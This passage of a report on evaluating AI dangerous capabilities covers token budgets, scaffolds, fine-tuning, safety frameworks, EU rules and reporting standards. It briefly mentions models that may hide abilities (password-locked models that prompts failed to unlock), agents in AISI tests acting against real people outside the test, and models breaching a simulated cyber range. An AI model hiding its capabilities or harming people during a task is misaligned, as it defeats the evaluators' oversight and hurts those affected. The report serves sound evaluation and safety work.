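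| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small because published tests already allow large budgets. Tokens still matter there, since AISI reports that performance on both rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, models stopped improving even within a small budget. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

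Feedback also affects scores. In half of the runs, the program reported whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. An attacker trying to log into a computer can often tell whether an attempt worked, so correctness feedback may be realistic in a test of dangerous capabilities. Someone asking a medical question usually gets no such feedback, so a score obtained with it could badly overstate how well the model would answer that person.

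Even for runs without feedback, the main score was lenient because it counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, which they consider closer to ordinary use, the solve rate fell on most benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro was an exception because models that found a correct answer there tended to keep it.

A flat curve also applies only to the scaffold tested. A better search strategy or different tools could still raise the score after extra tokens have stopped helping. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound.

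Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two recent models succeeded in every completed run of a difficult AISI simulation, while an older one always failed. The fastest model typically used tens of millions of tokens, so a limit of 2.5 million would almost certainly have made it look incapable. AISI noted that better scaffolding, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the results further. However, the simulation had no human defenders, and a configuration error made the start easier than intended, so the success doesn't prove that the models could defeat a well-defended organisation.

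### What companies and regulators ask for

Elicitation matters most when a developer says that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and describes safeguards for them. Better elicitation would change those classifications only if it showed that a model belonged in a higher category. But the card also concludes that none of the three reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and that conclusion depends on how well OpenAI elicited the ability.

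Outside testers can check such conclusions if they have enough access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version of the model it calls "railfree", access to the model's raw chain-of-thought, and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. METR concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, but its own measurement was unreliable, so it relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

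Companies' safety frameworks can be vague about the size of their safety buffers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework only 25% for explaining how it accounts for improvements after training. That framework says the company "may" test more often or adjust its alert threshold if rapid progress means that "our safety buffer is no longer adequate", but doesn't commit the company to doing either. The assessment asks for more detail about which improvements the company considered and how it forecast them. Without that detail, outsiders can't tell whether the buffer would cover a gap of 10 points or 25.

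Under METR's template for a company policy, the company experiments with several scaffolds when it tests agents, to avoid underestimating the model. The template also proposes conservative thresholds and forecasts of how much more training compute would take a model past them.

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to meet some of these duties, though they can also show compliance by other means. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026.

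According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the Code also requires companies that sign it to have independent evaluators test their models, unless they can't find a qualified evaluator or can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. That comparison depends partly on benchmark scores.

Similar scores in one setup are weak evidence that two models are similarly safe. In *ShellBench*, Muse Wonder Full and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored about 4 points apart in Claude Code and 20 points apart in Pi. A company that tested them only in Claude Code could miss a large difference in what they can do. Comparing models in several scaffolds and at several budgets would make the exemption safer.

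### Choosing among the remedies

Each way of improving a bare-model test deals with a different weakness:

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing several scaffolds | a poor match between model and scaffold | designs that nobody tried |
| Plotting score against budget | attempts that stop too early | gains from better tools or methods |
| Fine-tuning | abilities that prompts fail to bring out | whether training revealed the ability or taught it |
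| Publishing the full setup | comparison and independent checks | abilities the test itself did not elicit |
| Re-testing | scaffolds invented after release | harm that happens before the new test |
| Using a wider margin | improvements the testers did not find | improvements larger than the margin |

It makes sense to start a danger test with the bare model, since that setup takes the least work. If the model passes the threshold and the success is genuine, more elicitation can't change the conclusion. If it scores below the threshold, testers can add a good general scaffold, then larger budgets, and then fine-tuning where they have access. Fine-tuning is especially useful if the model might be hiding an ability, since prompts alone failed to unlock some of the password-locked models.

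Thorough testing still takes time and money. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) notes that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. Evaluators can save some of these by no longer repeating tasks once the results are clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program that does this but samples more cautiously when success rates are close to zero. In an illustrative evaluation with 200 tasks and ten planned attempts at each, it avoided 57% to 97% of the 2,000 attempts, depending on the setup, and reached equivalent overall conclusions. The program doesn't reduce the tokens each attempt needs, so a very long task remains expensive.

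Thorough elicitation can also create risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after agents acted against real people outside the test. AISI resumed most of its testing after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. Safe elicitation requires staff and secure facilities as well as tokens.

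Developers can directly measure the effect of future scaffolds only by re-testing models as those scaffolds appear. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that a developer probably can't test against an opponent that represents the entire machine-learning research community. It suggests forecasting improvements and monitoring them by repeating elicitation under fixed conditions. For example, a developer could keep one model unchanged and test it with the best public scaffold every few months. If its score rose from 30% to 38%, the developer would know that new scaffolds had brought that model 8 percentage points closer to the threshold, and could re-test other models near it.

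A company that hosts a model can respond to such a result by adding safeguards or restricting access. It can't do this for copies of published weights, so the original margin has to cover years of improvements, including fine-tuning and added experts. These gains can be much larger than 25 points. FlexOlmo's mathematics score rose by about 40 points after organisations added experts trained on new data. With a 40-point margin and a 50% threshold, only models that scored below 10% would pass. That may be too strict if the new data would make any public model equally dangerous, so testers should also make the same additions to an older open model and compare the two to see how much the new model contributes.

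### What a test result should include

A statement such as "the model scored 30%" leaves out most of what a reader needs to answer these questions. A more useful statement would be: "The model solved 30% of the tasks in one attempt each, with a command line, no feedback on its answers and 10 million tokens per task. Two engineers spent two weeks improving the scaffold on separate tasks, and the score was still rising at the token limit." A reader could then see that another team might score higher by using more tokens.

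An evaluation report should give the exact model version, reasoning settings, prompts, context management and any limits on time or cost. If the model was allowed several attempts at a task, the report should state who or what picked the best one. Complete transcripts and results for each task help others find faults in the test, although testers may need to keep dangerous details private.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets and comparing generations of models at the same budgets. AISI also wants testers to disclose limits on tokens, turns, time and spending, and says that not all organisations do so consistently. The cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed) is also useful, because a low success rate may look reassuring even when each success costs little. If each attempt costs $10 and 30% succeed,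 a success costs about $33.
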